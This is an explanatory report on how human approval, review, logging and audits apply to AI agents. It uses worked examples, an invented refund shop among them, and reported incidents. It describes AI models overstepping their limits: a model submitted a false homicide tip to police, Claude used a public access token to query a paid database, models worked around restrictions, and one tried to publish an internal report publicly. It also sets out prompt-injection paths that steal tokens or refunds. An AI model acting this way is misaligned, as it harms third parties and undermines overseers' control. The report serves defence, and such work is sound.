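In the table below, the shares of errors caught are invented for illustration, because neither comparison measured them. They are based on the assumption that most of the robot's errors stop the run or fail a simple check, while most of the agent's errors look like normal entries.

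| | Error rate | Errors | Share caught | Missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | 1.10% | 110 | 80% | 22 |
| Agent | 3.51% | 351 | 20% | 281 |
| Better agent | 1.00% | 100 | 20% | 80 |
| Better agent, with each amount checked against the order | 1.00% | 100 | 80% | 20 |

The better agent makes fewer errors than the robot, but the company misses almost four times as large a share of them. A manager who compared only the error rates would choose the agent and end up with more wrong payments. To match the robot without a better check, the agent would need an error rate below 0.28%, about a quarter of the robot's. Checking each amount against the purchase order would bring wrong payments slightly below the robot's level without improving the model. A fixed program can do this check, so it doesn't depend on the agent noticing its own mistake.

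Running costs matter much less. At Schulz and colleagues' prices, processing 10,000 documents would cost $300 with the robot and $1,870 with the agent, a difference of $1,570 that the overpayment on a single invoice could exceed.

The errors that get through may also be harder to trace with an agent. If a robot misreads one supplier's new invoice layout, it will probably misread every invoice with that layout the same way, so an accountant who finds one mistake knows where to look for the rest. Nobody could say why the medical-report agent's errors varied from week to week. An accountant who found one mistake by an agent like that would have little idea where to look for others.

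The company could also keep the robot for ordinary invoices and use an agent only for those in the exception queue. The agent would then handle the few hundred invoices that a person was going to look at anyway, instead of all 10,000.

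## Do human approval and monitoring still work as safeguards?

A company that doesn't fully trust an agent usually has a person approve its actions beforehand, review the results, or check logs and respond to alerts. Companies have long overseen clerks and scripts in these ways, but each method relies on assumptions that an agent can break.

| Kind of oversight | Assumption about speed | Assumption about volume | Assumption about the actor |
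|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before an action | The work can wait for an answer | The approver has time to read every request | Whoever asks can explain the request and will accept a refusal |
| Review of the result | A mistake does little harm before the check | Reviewers can keep up with the work | Mistakes look like mistakes to a colleague |
| Logs and alerts | Someone can respond before the damage spreads | Unusual entries stand out | The account's owner performed the action |

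The assumptions about speed fail most visibly. For example, Summer Yue had to run to her computer to stop an agent from deleting her email.

### Approving a run before the agent starts

GitHub lets a project require a maintainer's approval before an outside contribution can start a job. Without approval, the agent never runs, so every pipeline attack that Isbarov and colleagues studied fails, but the contributor also doesn't get the automatic review that the project installed the agent to provide. Once the maintainer approves, the agent reads the same text with the same permissions, and the project is exposed again. The researchers therefore treat approval as a different way of running the service. They left it out of their tests and don't give it a success rate as a defence.

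The argument is strongest when a maintainer approves a contribution without reading it. A maintainer who reads it first might notice an added `CLAUDE.md` file with odd instructions and refuse to approve it. But that maintainer has then done part of the agent's job, and may still miss text in HTML comments, which the agent will read but GitHub's pages don't display.

Approval can also come later, after the agent has read the text but before it takes a specific action, such as posting a comment. The maintainer could then see a stolen key in the comment and refuse. This gives the approver something concrete to judge but produces far more requests. Coding agents on programmers' own computers often work this way, and most of the evidence on how people approve requests comes from these agents.

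### What the approver has to see

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that user review was a factor in 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval request didn't include enough information, usually because it showed a command but not the command's effect on their files. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code that file contains.

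In Claude Code's "auto mode", an automatic reviewer checks the agent's actions and blocks risky ones. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic strengthened the reviewer mainly by giving it more context. Before a command that could discard unsaved changes, the reviewer receives the current state of the project. Before an upload, it checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted, because the same upload can be routine or a leak depending on where it goes. A human approver needs the same facts, but often can't get them from the command alone.

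Suppose an agent asks a support engineer to approve "add comment to ticket 512". To judge the request, the engineer needs to see the comment and know that the customer can read it and that one of its paragraphs comes from a confidential page. The engineer should also know that the customer's own ticket led the agent to open that page.

It also matters whether approvers can see the original task. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, several participants described agents that did more than expected without leaving their permitted workspace. Similarly, when someone at Anthropic asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, Claude chose a role with full administrative control, which auto mode blocked. An approver who saw only the role's name might not have noticed that it exceeded the request.

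*Let the Agent Do It?* notes that more transparency doesn't always make oversight easier, and suggests highlighting important actions, unexpected behaviour and the resources the agent used instead of showing everything. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) organises permissions around everyday consequences, such as spending, sending, deleting and accessing private information. That seems a better basis for approval requests to office staff, who may not understand a shell command but know what sending a file to a customer means.

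### How often people catch a dangerous request

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic. Most requests are probably harmless, so this doesn't prove that users are careless. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because users may reject a plan over its design rather than its safety. But the difference suggests that people do push back when they have a proposal to read.

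Many users have reduced the number of approval requests they receive. In June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule letting some shell commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed.

Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

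Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the common term "approval fatigue" for people no longer paying close attention to what they approve. Fatigue can explain the fall from 17% to 5%, but not why the rate started so low. Even early in the session, about five in six testers approved a dangerous command. They may have been used to approving commands without close attention in their own work, failed to understand the command, or cared less because the project wasn't theirs. Programmers protecting their own company's database might do better, but they would have to do much better for approval to be a dependable safeguard.

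Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly. The experiment is still better evidence than Anthropic's comparison of real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those approved manually and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. This comparison wasn't controlled, so the people using each mode may have been doing different work. Anthropic also relied on a model to grade the harm.

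Asking the testers to back up the automatic reviewer would have added little, because they refused only six (about 5%) of the 116 dangerous commands it missed. But the testers also had to answer ordinary requests, and they might have been more attentive if they had seen only the cases where the reviewer had trouble. Auto mode now does something like this by returning to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

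Habitual approval also causes trouble for systems that learn from a user's past decisions. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that people may keep approving out of habit, fatigue or a need to get on with their work. A system that treats these approvals as growing trust would ask for approval even less often.

Refusing a request doesn't always stop an agent from seeking the same result another way. One practitioner in that study refused several requests, then saw the agent try another approach and couldn't tell whether it still respected the intended limit. A clerk who isn't allowed to email a file would normally understand that posting it online is also forbidden. But when an upload to an internal drive failed at Anthropic, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, and auto mode had to stop it. Prohibiting a result, such as sending the report outside the company, is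 therefore more useful than refusing one command.

### Where approval works

Approval is more likely to work when requests are rare and specific, and when someone can undo a mistake. Suppose an agent makes 200 approval requests a day. A reviewer who spent 30 seconds on each would need an hour and 40 minutes, and few people would keep reading carefully. If the company requires approval only for the five requests that would send something outside or delete records, the same reviewer could spend five minutes on each and finish in 25 minutes.

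Some engineers already divide their work this way. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes one, Kai, who uses auto mode for all his own coding but reviews each action when the work affects other teams. For example, he checks Claude's comments on a colleague's code before Claude posts them. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

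This advice is sensible, but Anthropic doesn't report testing people who received only a few well-explained requests. The closest evidence comes from testers early in their sessions, who still missed most of the dangerous commands. Making requests rarer probably won't help enough if they are still hard to understand.

Reversibility matters because even a careful approver will miss something. Someone who wrongly approves a draft reply can still delete it before sending, but a payment or a deletion may be final. Approval is still worth having for those actions, as long as it isn't the only protection.

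### Reviewing finished work

Reviewing results spares people the constant interruptions of approval requests. At Adobe, agents build and check web pages in auto mode, and engineers review the finished changes. But people may end up spending the time they save on approvals on review instead. Anthropic reports that, among its business customers, people who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests. If reviewers have no extra time, they can spend only 80% as long on each one.

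The burden also depends on the kind of work. Reid and colleagues note that programs can check software and that its errors surface quickly, while a qualified practitioner must assess legal work. If a law firm's agent drafts twice as many contracts, the firm's lawyers may need twice as much time to check them.

Even a careful reviewer may see only part of what the agent did. An agent can leak a password while writing an accurate report, and the report will still look fine. Review works best when the agent's only effect is the output under review, such as an unsent draft.

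Reviewers can also go wrong by relying on the agent's own assessment. Isbarov and colleagues tested a setup in which the agent could comment on a pull request but not merge it. All nine of their pull request attacks still succeeded, and in four of them the agent's review failed to report a harmful change. Even with this restriction, the maintainer has to read the code and not just the agent's review.

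### When the log names the employee

If nobody catches a mistake in time, investigators turn to the logs to find out who made it. The demonstration in which a coding agent deleted a table of insurance claims shows how little they may learn from a log. Migdal states that Eve Security ran it as "a controlled demo", so it isn't evidence that any insurer lost its records. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, republished the post in August 2026 under a title saying the agent "dropped a production table", which sounds like an accident at a real company.

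The log would have the same gap after a real loss. Because a database account looks the same whoever uses it, an investigator would see that an authorised account had deleted the table, but not that an agent had followed an instruction in a file.

An investigator who relies on an employee's login may identify the wrong person, as with Atlassian's audit log. The company might then blame someone who never knew about the action. An employee who deleted the table on purpose could also blame the agent, and the company might be unable to disprove it.

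Alerts may not help either. Migdal points out that reading a ticket, loading a file of instructions and opening a database connection can each look ordinary, even when together they lead to a deleted table.

A more useful log would record which agent used which tool, what it did, and what it acted on, along with who started the task and any outside text the agent had read. If someone approved the action, the log should also keep exactly what the approval request showed them. A recorded click alone is weak evidence that the person understood what they were approving, given how many of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command.

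### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026 an Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic was running an automated test in which the model made up tasks on randomly selected web pages and carried them out. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that one page had a form for tips. The model wrote that it remembered someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page gave no description. It left the name and contact fields empty.

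A public tip form depends on the assumption that *a person with something to report is filling it in*. A frightened witness might leave out their name, so a missing name isn't suspicious.

Anthropic's instructions also failed to rule out submitting forms, though they told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. Someone writing a script would have had to specify which forms to submit and what to put in them, whereas the model was left to use its judgement about anything the instructions didn't prohibit.

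Anthropic didn't find the tip in its own test logs until 28 September, 72 days later, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The logs had recorded the action, but nobody had noticed it. The company told the police on 7 or 8 October, depending on the account, and the department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

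The police hadn't noticed the tip either. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the tip had been marked as spam and never forwarded, and that police found it in the website's records only after Anthropic told them. The spam marking kept the false tip from investigators, but probably also made it less likely that anyone would read it and ask where it came from.

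The tip was one of several unintended actions that Anthropic disclosed on 9 October, some involving US government websites. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) states that the cases found had "minimal real-world impact". In one, Claude Mythos 5 used an access token from a state agency's public dashboard to query its database without paying the required fee. Anthropic attributes most of the cases to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic believes the model that sent the tip was only producing example content. If so, an alert for attempts to get around restrictions might have missed the tip, because there was no restriction to get around.

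Anthropic had already done one incomplete search of its logs that summer. In July it reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during security tests. It found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of runs that might have had internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says this scan left out some relevant transcripts, which contained a fourth incident from January. Staff came across the missing transcripts in August while preparing material for METR, an outside evaluator.

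The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. A person working full time would need about 77 years to read that many at one minute each. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Anthropic published this result on 9 September, 19 days before it found the false tip. The search may not have included that test, or the reviewers may not have considered a web form serious enough to report.

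Anthropic has since built tools that blocked all the October cases in testing. The test was limited because the company already knew about those cases, and a new kind of mistake might still get through. Bot Mutiny reports that Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, welcomed the disclosure but told TechCrunch that it showed the need for independent checks. Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

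## How can an organisation audit the assumptions an agent inherits?

Approval and monitoring come into play once an agent is at work. An audit of inherited assumptions can start earlier, by asking why anyone believed the workflow was safe and whether that reason still holds with an agent in it. A team can do this in eight steps, each with a written result:

1. Draw the workflow as it runs today, including old scripts that nobody maintains. The result is a diagram.
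2. For each input, list everyone who can write to it. The result is a list of writers.
3. For each login, token and key, list everything it could do, whatever the old script did with it. The result is a list of permissions.
4. Follow outsiders' text through shared caches, synchronised records and configuration files into other teams' systems. The result is a list of boundary crossings.
5. Find every later step that trusts the agent's output. Together with the earlier lists, this gives a table of dangerous paths.
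6. Write each safeguard as a sentence beginning "this is safe because", and mark the sentences that name a fixed program or a person. The result is an assumption table.
7. Test the doubtful sentences on the live workflow with harmless data. The result is a record of which ones held.
8. Decide which changes will reopen the audit. The result is a list of triggers, with someone responsible for watching them.

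### A support address that pays refunds

Suppose an online shop has one email address for customer support. A ticket program turns each email into a ticket and links it to the customer account with the sender's address. Previously, a keyword rule sorted the tickets. A clerk then read each one, looked up the account and, if the claim seemed fair, used a form to issue a refund of up to $100. Larger refunds went to a supervisor.

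The shop now gives this work to an agent, which classifies each ticket, looks up the account, issues refunds of up to $100 and writes the reply. Ten copies can run at once. The agent uses the clerks' login for tickets and accounts, and the old form's key to the payment service for refunds. The shop is invented, but most of its faults resemble ones that researchers have found in real products.

### The diagram and the list of writers

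Security engineers usually do the first two steps as part of threat modelling. They draw a diagram of the outside parties, the programs, the data stores and the data flows between them. They mark the trust boundaries, where data passes from one party's control to another's, and work through a checklist of threats at each one. Microsoft engineers devised the best-known checklist, STRIDE, in 1999. It covers impersonation, tampering, actions that someone can later deny, information leaks, disruption of service, and gaining extra privileges.

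This method is good at exposing forgotten connections, but it predates programs that might follow instructions in the text they read. An analyst who labels an arrow only "customer email" will miss the possibility that the email contains instructions. Each arrow into an agent therefore needs a second label naming the people whose instructions could arrive along it.

The diagram also leaves out whatever the people who drew it don't know about. A build cache like the one in the Cline case is easy to miss. Following a few real items through the logs is a better guide than the design document. When the shop's team follows ten recent tickets, it finds two things nobody had mentioned: an old script that sends a free replacement whenever a ticket is labelled *lost parcel*, and a connection that copies tickets labelled *bug* into the developers' tracker.

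A vendor's demonstration is a poor substitute for such records. In the bank's trial of ten agent platforms, a panel watched live demonstrations and scored each platform on nine supposedly separate qualities, such as memory and planning. Eight of the nine scores rose and fell almost exactly with the total. Ali and colleagues conclude that the panel was partly scoring the presentation, and they recommend asking vendors for evaluation reports and traces (step-by-step records of what the agent did).

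The list of writers is usually longer than people expect. Anyone can write the subject, body and attachments of an email to the shop. Customers typed the names and delivery notes in their account records, so a lookup in the shop's own database also returns text from outsiders. All the staff and two outside contractors can edit the internal web page where the agent reads the refund policy.

### What each credential could do

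An old script may have used only a small part of the permissions it held, so reading its code may not reveal them all. The team has to query the service that issued the credential or check its settings. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that API keys tend to give broad access and work for anyone who holds them. People also leave them in configuration files and logs, and an agent that runs into an obstacle may find one and use it. The list should therefore include every credential the agent could reach, as well as those it was meant to have.

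In the shop, the clerks' login opens every customer's account, because a clerk might get a question from any customer. The payment key can refund any payment in full. The $100 limit was in the clerks' form, which the agent doesn't use, so the agent's only limit is a sentence in its prompt. A reviewer who knew that clerks had a $100 limit could easily have assumed that the agent had one too.

### Following a stranger's email

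The team can now do taint analysis by hand, following outsiders' text along the arrows and through the agent's answers. TaintAWI does this for GitHub workflows, but Wang and colleagues left cache poisoning out of scope. It could flag an issue title that reaches an agent, but it would miss the part of Khan's route through Cline where altered cache files enter a release job. The shop's team should look for similar gaps wherever two systems share storage.

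Taint analysis works well for finding scripts that trust the agent's answer. But it also marks nearly everything downstream of the agent, so a busy team needs a way to decide which paths matter.

Toxic flow analysis starts from the agent's tools. Invariant Labs (2025), a research group owned by the security company Snyk, introduced it because an agent might use its tools in any combination. Five tools have 31 possible combinations, and 20 have more than a million, too many to review one at a time. The method builds a graph of the sequences in which the agent could use its tools. It labels each tool by how trustworthy its output is, how sensitive its data is and whether it can send data out, then scores the sequences that would break a security rule. It can also use records of what the agent did in deployment.

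To check whether data could leak, the analyst looks for three kinds of tool, which Snyk Labs' *What is the “Cursor + Jira MCP 0-Click” vulnerability?* (2025) calls untrusted content, private data and public sink. These are the parts of Willison's lethal trifecta. The shop's agent has all three, since it reads tickets, looks up accounts and sends replies. But an attacker needs only a ticket and the refund tool to steal a refund, so a team that checked only for the trifecta would miss the most obvious way to lose money. Snyk also labels some tools as destructive, and the shop should add a label for tools that move money or goods.

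| Path | Type of flow | What an outsider could gain | Does the refund limit help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email → agent → refund | Prompt-to-Agent | Money | Yes |
| Email → agent → account lookup → reply | Prompt-to-Agent | Another customer's address and orders | No |
| Email → agent → label *lost parcel* → replacement script | Prompt-to-Script | Free goods | No |
| Email → ticket → developers' tracker → a developer's coding agent | Prompt-to-Agent, in another team | Code or passwords | No |
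| Policy page → agent → refunds on many tickets | Prompt-to-Agent, through a contractor | Money | Yes |

Snyk offers a free scanner that looks for toxic flows. Until August 2025 it checked only tools that users had added themselves, so it would have missed the attack on Cursor through a Jira ticket, which relied on Cursor's built-in tools. According to Snyk's *Agent Scan*, the current version searches a computer's configuration files and, to check a tool server, runs the commands in that server's configuration. People should read those commands before approving the scan.

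Thoughtworks' *Toxic flow analysis for AI* (2026) calls the method a "primary technique" for finding unsafe paths. Thoughtworks is a software consultancy with no scanner to promote. But it puts the method in its "Assess" category, which is for things worth exploring, and not among those it recommends adopting.

### "This is safe because..."

A table of paths shows what could happen but not why everyone thought the workflow was safe, and the team has to recheck those reasons. The sixth step is adapted from assumption-based planning, which the research institute RAND developed for the US Army to find weak points in long-term plans.

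Planners first write down what a plan takes for granted. An assumption is load-bearing if the plan would have to change should the assumption prove false, and vulnerable if some plausible event could make it false while the plan is in use. Planners give the most attention to assumptions that are both. For each one, they choose a signpost (an early sign that it is failing), a shaping action to keep it true, and a hedging action in case it fails.

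The shop's team fills in its table by asking the clerks what used to stop bad refunds.

| "This is safe because..." | Depends on | With the agent |
|---|---|---|
| a clerk would question an odd request | A person | False: the agent may carry it out |
| the form rejects refunds over $100 | A fixed program | False: the agent doesn't use the form |
| a clerk issues at most 12 refunds an hour | A person | False: ten copies can work at once |
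| nobody issues refunds at the weekend | A person | False: the agent never stops |
| only clerks apply the label *lost parcel* | A person | False: the agent applies it after reading an outsider's email |
| the ticket program links each email to the right customer | A fixed program | Doubtful: it checks only the sender's address, which can be forged |
| refunds go back to the card that paid | A fixed program | Doubtful: nobody has tried the key with another card |
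| staff write the refund policy | A person | Doubtful: contractors can edit it |
| the payment service won't refund more than the customer paid | A fixed program | True: the service still checks |

A marked sentence needs checking. A safeguard that depends on a fixed program survives if that program can still block the agent from causing harm, which is true of the payment service but not of the form. Safeguards that depend on a person are harder to keep, because the person may have been doing several jobs. The clerk, for example, also limited how fast and at what hours work was done, though nobody had thought of either limit as a control.

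The assumption that refunds return only to the card that paid is critical, because it means a stranger needs a real purchase to refund. If refunds can go to any card, a stranger can get money just by sending an email. Any refund to a card that didn't make the payment would be a good warning sign that the assumption no longer holds.

### Refunds that go wrong without an attacker

The methods used so far trace text from potentially hostile people, so they find few of the mistakes an agent makes by itself. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, covers these mistakes better. Safety engineers use it for systems such as aircraft and medical pumps. They draw the system as control loops, in which a controller sends commands to a process and receives feedback. They then start from the losses they want to prevent and identify the hazards that could cause them,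 the unsafe control actions, and the constraints that would prevent those actions. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) notes that this analysis can expose accidents among parts that are each "working as designed".

In the shop, the agent is the controller and a refund is a control action. STPA asks four questions about each action.

| How could a refund be unsafe? | Example | Resulting constraint |
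|---|---|---|
| The agent doesn't issue it when it should | It misclassifies a valid claim and closes the ticket | A customer can always reach a person |
| The agent issues it when it shouldn't | It mixes up two orders in one email | The order must belong to the ticket's customer |
| The timing or order is wrong | The payment service is slow to confirm, so the agent tries again | Each claim gets one refund, however often the agent asks |
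| It goes on too long or stops too soon | The agent keeps applying a product recall's terms after the recall ends | Special terms expire on a set date |

Engineers then ask why the controller might do each of these things, and the cause is often faulty feedback. Here the customer supplies some of the feedback. If a customer emails to say that a parcel never arrived and the agent has no access to delivery records, it has only the customer's word. A clerk had the same problem but could phone the courier.

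STPA takes a lot of work because the team must ask the same four questions about every action, not only the refund. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* presents a tool that uses a language model to help with the analysis, then applies STPA to the tool itself, because a mistake in the analysis could leave a hazard in the system. A team that uses a model to draft its assumption table should check the draft with the people who used to do the job.

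### The most the agent could lose in an hour

Refunds are the easiest path to put a figure on. Assume the team has already moved the $100 limit from the prompt into the refund tool, so that the tool rejects anything larger. Then:

maximum loss per hour = largest refund × refunds possible per hour

Five clerks issuing 12 refunds an hour each could lose at most $6,000 an hour. If each copy of the agent takes 20 seconds per refund, ten copies could issue 1,800 refunds an hour and lose up to $180,000. The shop normally issues 20 refunds in its busiest hour, so it could cap refunds at 40 an hour without troubling many customers. The last column below covers the 64 hours from Friday at 5 p.m. to Monday at 9 a.m., when nobody is checking.

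| | Refunds possible per hour | Maximum loss per hour | Maximum loss over a weekend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five clerks | 60 | $6,000 | $0 (office closed) |
| Agent, no rate limit | 1,800 | $180,000 | $11,520,000 |
| Agent, 40 refunds an hour | 40 | $4,000 | $256,000 |
| Agent, 40 an hour and $10,000 in any 24 hours | 40 | $4,000 | $30,000 |

With the hourly cap, the agent can lose less in an hour than the clerks could. But an auditor who checked only the hourly figure would miss that the agent can still lose $256,000 over a weekend, because it keeps working when the clerks would have been at home.

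These figures are upper limits. A thief may run out of orders to refund long before reaching them, especially if refunds go only to the card used for the purchase. But the limits hold only if the cap counts refunds across all ten copies. A cap of 40 for each copy would allow $40,000 an hour. If the count resets on the hour, someone could also trigger 40 refunds just before two o'clock and 40 more just after.

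The figures exclude the cost of free replacements, which the refund cap doesn't limit, and of sending a customer's address to a stranger.

### Live tests and reasons to audit again

The doubtful rows of the assumption table need testing. In the GitInject experiments, simulators missed most of the attacks that worked on GitHub's real machines, so the shop should test its real ticket program and connections, using invented customers and test payments. Three tests would settle most of its doubts:

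- Use the agent's key to try refunding a test payment to a different card.
- Send an email that falsely appears to come from an invented customer, and see whether the ticket program links it to that customer's account.
- Write from an outside address asking for another invented customer's details, and see what the reply contains.

The first two tests check fixed programs, so one clear result remains valid until somebody changes the settings. Payment services often issue separate keys for testing, so the team also has to confirm that the live key has the same restrictions.

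The third test checks the model's behaviour, and a pass is much weaker evidence. If the agent refuses all 20 test emails, the true success rate for such emails could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence). Even if it were only 2%, an outsider who sent 200 emails would have a 98% chance of at least one success, assuming the attempts are independent. The team shouldn't mark a safeguard as sound because the model refused a few times.

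The shop would reopen its audit when someone changes the model, the prompt or the refund policy, adds a tool, widens a credential, raises a limit, connects another system to the tickets, or writes a script that uses the agent's labels. Repeating the third test may be enough after a model change, because the permissions stay the same, but a new tool creates new paths, so the team would have to go back to the third step.

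Other triggers are outside the team's control. GitHub made Cline's cache easier to poison by changing how quickly it cleared old files. In the shop, a developer who starts using a coding agent opens the fourth path in the table, even if customer support has changed nothing. Someone therefore needs to read suppliers' release notes and keep track of other teams' agents.

### What OWASP and NIST ask for

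The best-known checklist for agents is the *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* from OWASP (2025), a software security non-profit. More than 100 people contributed to it. Its entries include hijacked goals, misused tools, abused identities and privileges, poisoned memory and failures that spread from one agent to another.

The list is more useful for checking a finished assumption table than for building one. Because it is organised by risk, the shop wouldn't learn from it that a clerk's working hours used to cap its losses. The list does include poisoned memory, which is missing from the shop's table. If the agent keeps notes about customers between tickets, an outsider's email today could influence a refund next month, so the notes belong on the shop's list of inputs.

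NIST's work on agents in 2026 consists largely of questions and drafts. In January, its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) asked how to assess a particular agent system, how mature the methods were, how agents interact with older systems, and how well people could undo an agent's unwanted actions. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) asked how to give an agent the least privilege it needs when nobody can fully predict its actions. It proposed a project on identifying agents, logging what they do, and tracking the sources of their prompts and data. Tracking those sources would help with the shop's list of writers. The project would begin with agents inside organisations and leave out those from untrusted outside sources.

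The August post gives the most direct advice. It recommends giving each agent its own identity, tied to the person or system operating it, and short-lived credentials with narrow permissions. It also urges organisations to check how they handle logins and permissions against current standards before they add agents. This advice covers the third step of the audit well but barely addresses most of the others.

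NIST has also planned lists of security controls for single agents and groups of agents, based on its general catalogue for computer systems. On 20 October, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still described both lists as proposed and offered an outline only for predictive AI. The title follows an executive order of 29 September that told US agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", so the search term for newer guidance is "SI agents".

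*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) sets out ten voluntary practices, including testing the monitoring itself and checking containment before restarting an agent. The agencies wrote them mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but they may also suit organisations that use them. Their definition of a control incident covers only actions that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take. A shop whose agent issues refunds has to plan for both a double refund caused by a slow confirmation, which might count as a control incident, and a refund requested by a stranger's email, which would not.

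On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft catalogue of attacks on agents and ways to limit those attacks, open for comment until 18 December. The shop can use these documents to find gaps, but NIST doesn't yet have a finished checklist for agents.

### What an audit can miss

The sixth step is the weakest, because people can write down only the assumptions they notice. The police department with the online tip form probably never wrote "this is safe because a person fills it in". Asking the clerks which requests they used to refuse, and why, will reveal some of the missing assumptions, and past complaints and near misses may reveal more.

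A team can also roughly estimate how many assumptions it has missed. Software engineers sometimes have two groups inspect the same program separately and compare their findings, a method borrowed from counting wild animals. Suppose one group lists 12 assumptions, the other lists 10, and six appear on both lists. The estimated total is 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20. Together the groups found 16 different assumptions, so about four remain. The true number is probably higher, because both groups tend to notice the obvious assumptions and overlook the same obscure ones.

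After a model update, audit results from the old model may not apply to the new one, and a company that uses a vendor's hosted agent may not learn of the change until later. Updates can also weaken the controls around the model. Reid and colleagues warn that some oversight techniques depend on properties of current models that may not last. Repeating a small set of live tests every week would catch some changes, but only in the behaviour those tests cover.

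There is also little evidence that audits reduce incidents. No published study appears to have compared organisations that audit their agents in this way with those that don't. Maintainers accepted or fixed some of the cases that Wang and colleagues reported, so looking for these faults does find real ones, but it isn't known whether anyone would have exploited them. The methods have longer track records in other fields, such as aviation. Unlike an aircraft's control system, however, an agent may read emails from strangers, and its makers may replace it every few months.

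The General Services Administration couldn't keep up yearly reviews even of robots that followed fixed scripts, so an organisation with hundreds of agents may also struggle to complete all eight audit steps for each one. A team with time for only part of the work could start with the list of permissions, because removing a permission the agent doesn't need also limits the harm from assumptions that nobody thought to write down.

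## Which changes to a workflow limit the damage?

An audit gives a team a list of ways an outsider's text or the agent's own mistakes could cause harm. The team can respond in three main ways: rely on a model trained to resist injected instructions, restructure the workflow so that a deceived agent can do little damage, or keep the step deterministic and use AI only to write or repair the script.

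Restructuring the workflow should usually come first when it has to process text from strangers, because this works even if the model fails to recognise an attack. It helps much less when the workflow's output is the agent's judgement, as in a code review, so the team then depends on the model to recognise attacks. A deterministic script is safer than either approach, but it can't do much of the work that people want agents for.

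### Relying on a resistant model

Using a model that resists prompt injection doesn't make the workflow less useful. It can also stop attacks that no permission setting would block, such as the configuration file that got an AI code reviewer to overlook a flaw. Two of the nine models in the GitInject tests resisted that attack.

In 2026 tests, attacks succeeded anywhere from never to most of the time, depending on the model and on where the hostile text was. In the GitInject tests, most models refused hostile instructions in pull requests and issues but followed them in configuration files. In *Your Mailbox Is Mine*, even the most resistant model fell for false mailbox notices in more than half of the trials. Newer models may do better.

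The software around the model also affects whether an attack succeeds. Isbarov and colleagues took two attacks on Claude Code and adapted them for GitLab and for an agent that reviews pull requests on Hugging Face. When the attacker's instructions were in a pull request's description, an attempt to steal a token failed all five times on GitHub and GitLab but worked all five times on Hugging Face. The researchers suspect that the Hugging Face agent gives the description the same authority as the owner's instructions, though they didn't test this. A vendor's published resistance rate may therefore not hold in a customer's workflow.

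Small tests also can't show that a success rate is low. If all five trials fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 43.4%, at 95% confidence.

### Why a low success rate may not be enough

An attacker who fails can usually send another email or open another issue. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

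1 − (1 − p)^n

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65.1% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |

To keep the risk over 1,000 attempts below 1%, the model could fail only about once in 100,000 attempts. Confirming that rate with 95% confidence would take about 300,000 test attacks, all of them failing.

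The formula assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. Real attacks often break this assumption. Every GitInject attack on GitHub either worked in all five runs or failed in all five, so resending a failed attack probably wouldn't have helped. An average success rate of 1% could mean that one wording in 100 always works and the others never do. An attacker who kept sending the same wording would then usually fail, while one who tried 100 different wordings would have a good chance of finding one that worked.

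Attackers can also learn from their failures, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed than the formula predicts. Defenders can adapt too, for example by blocking an account after its first odd message. The table is therefore a rough guide, but it shows why a company shouldn't treat a 1% success rate as a 1% risk.

Even perfect resistance to injection would leave the agent's own mistakes.

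### Limiting what a deceived agent can do

A team that restructures a workflow assumes that the agent will sometimes do the wrong thing and arranges the rest of the workflow to contain the harm. GitHub designed its Agentic Workflows this way. The company assumes that an agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't and will misuse the channels it has. For an agent that labels new issues, a team could make six changes:

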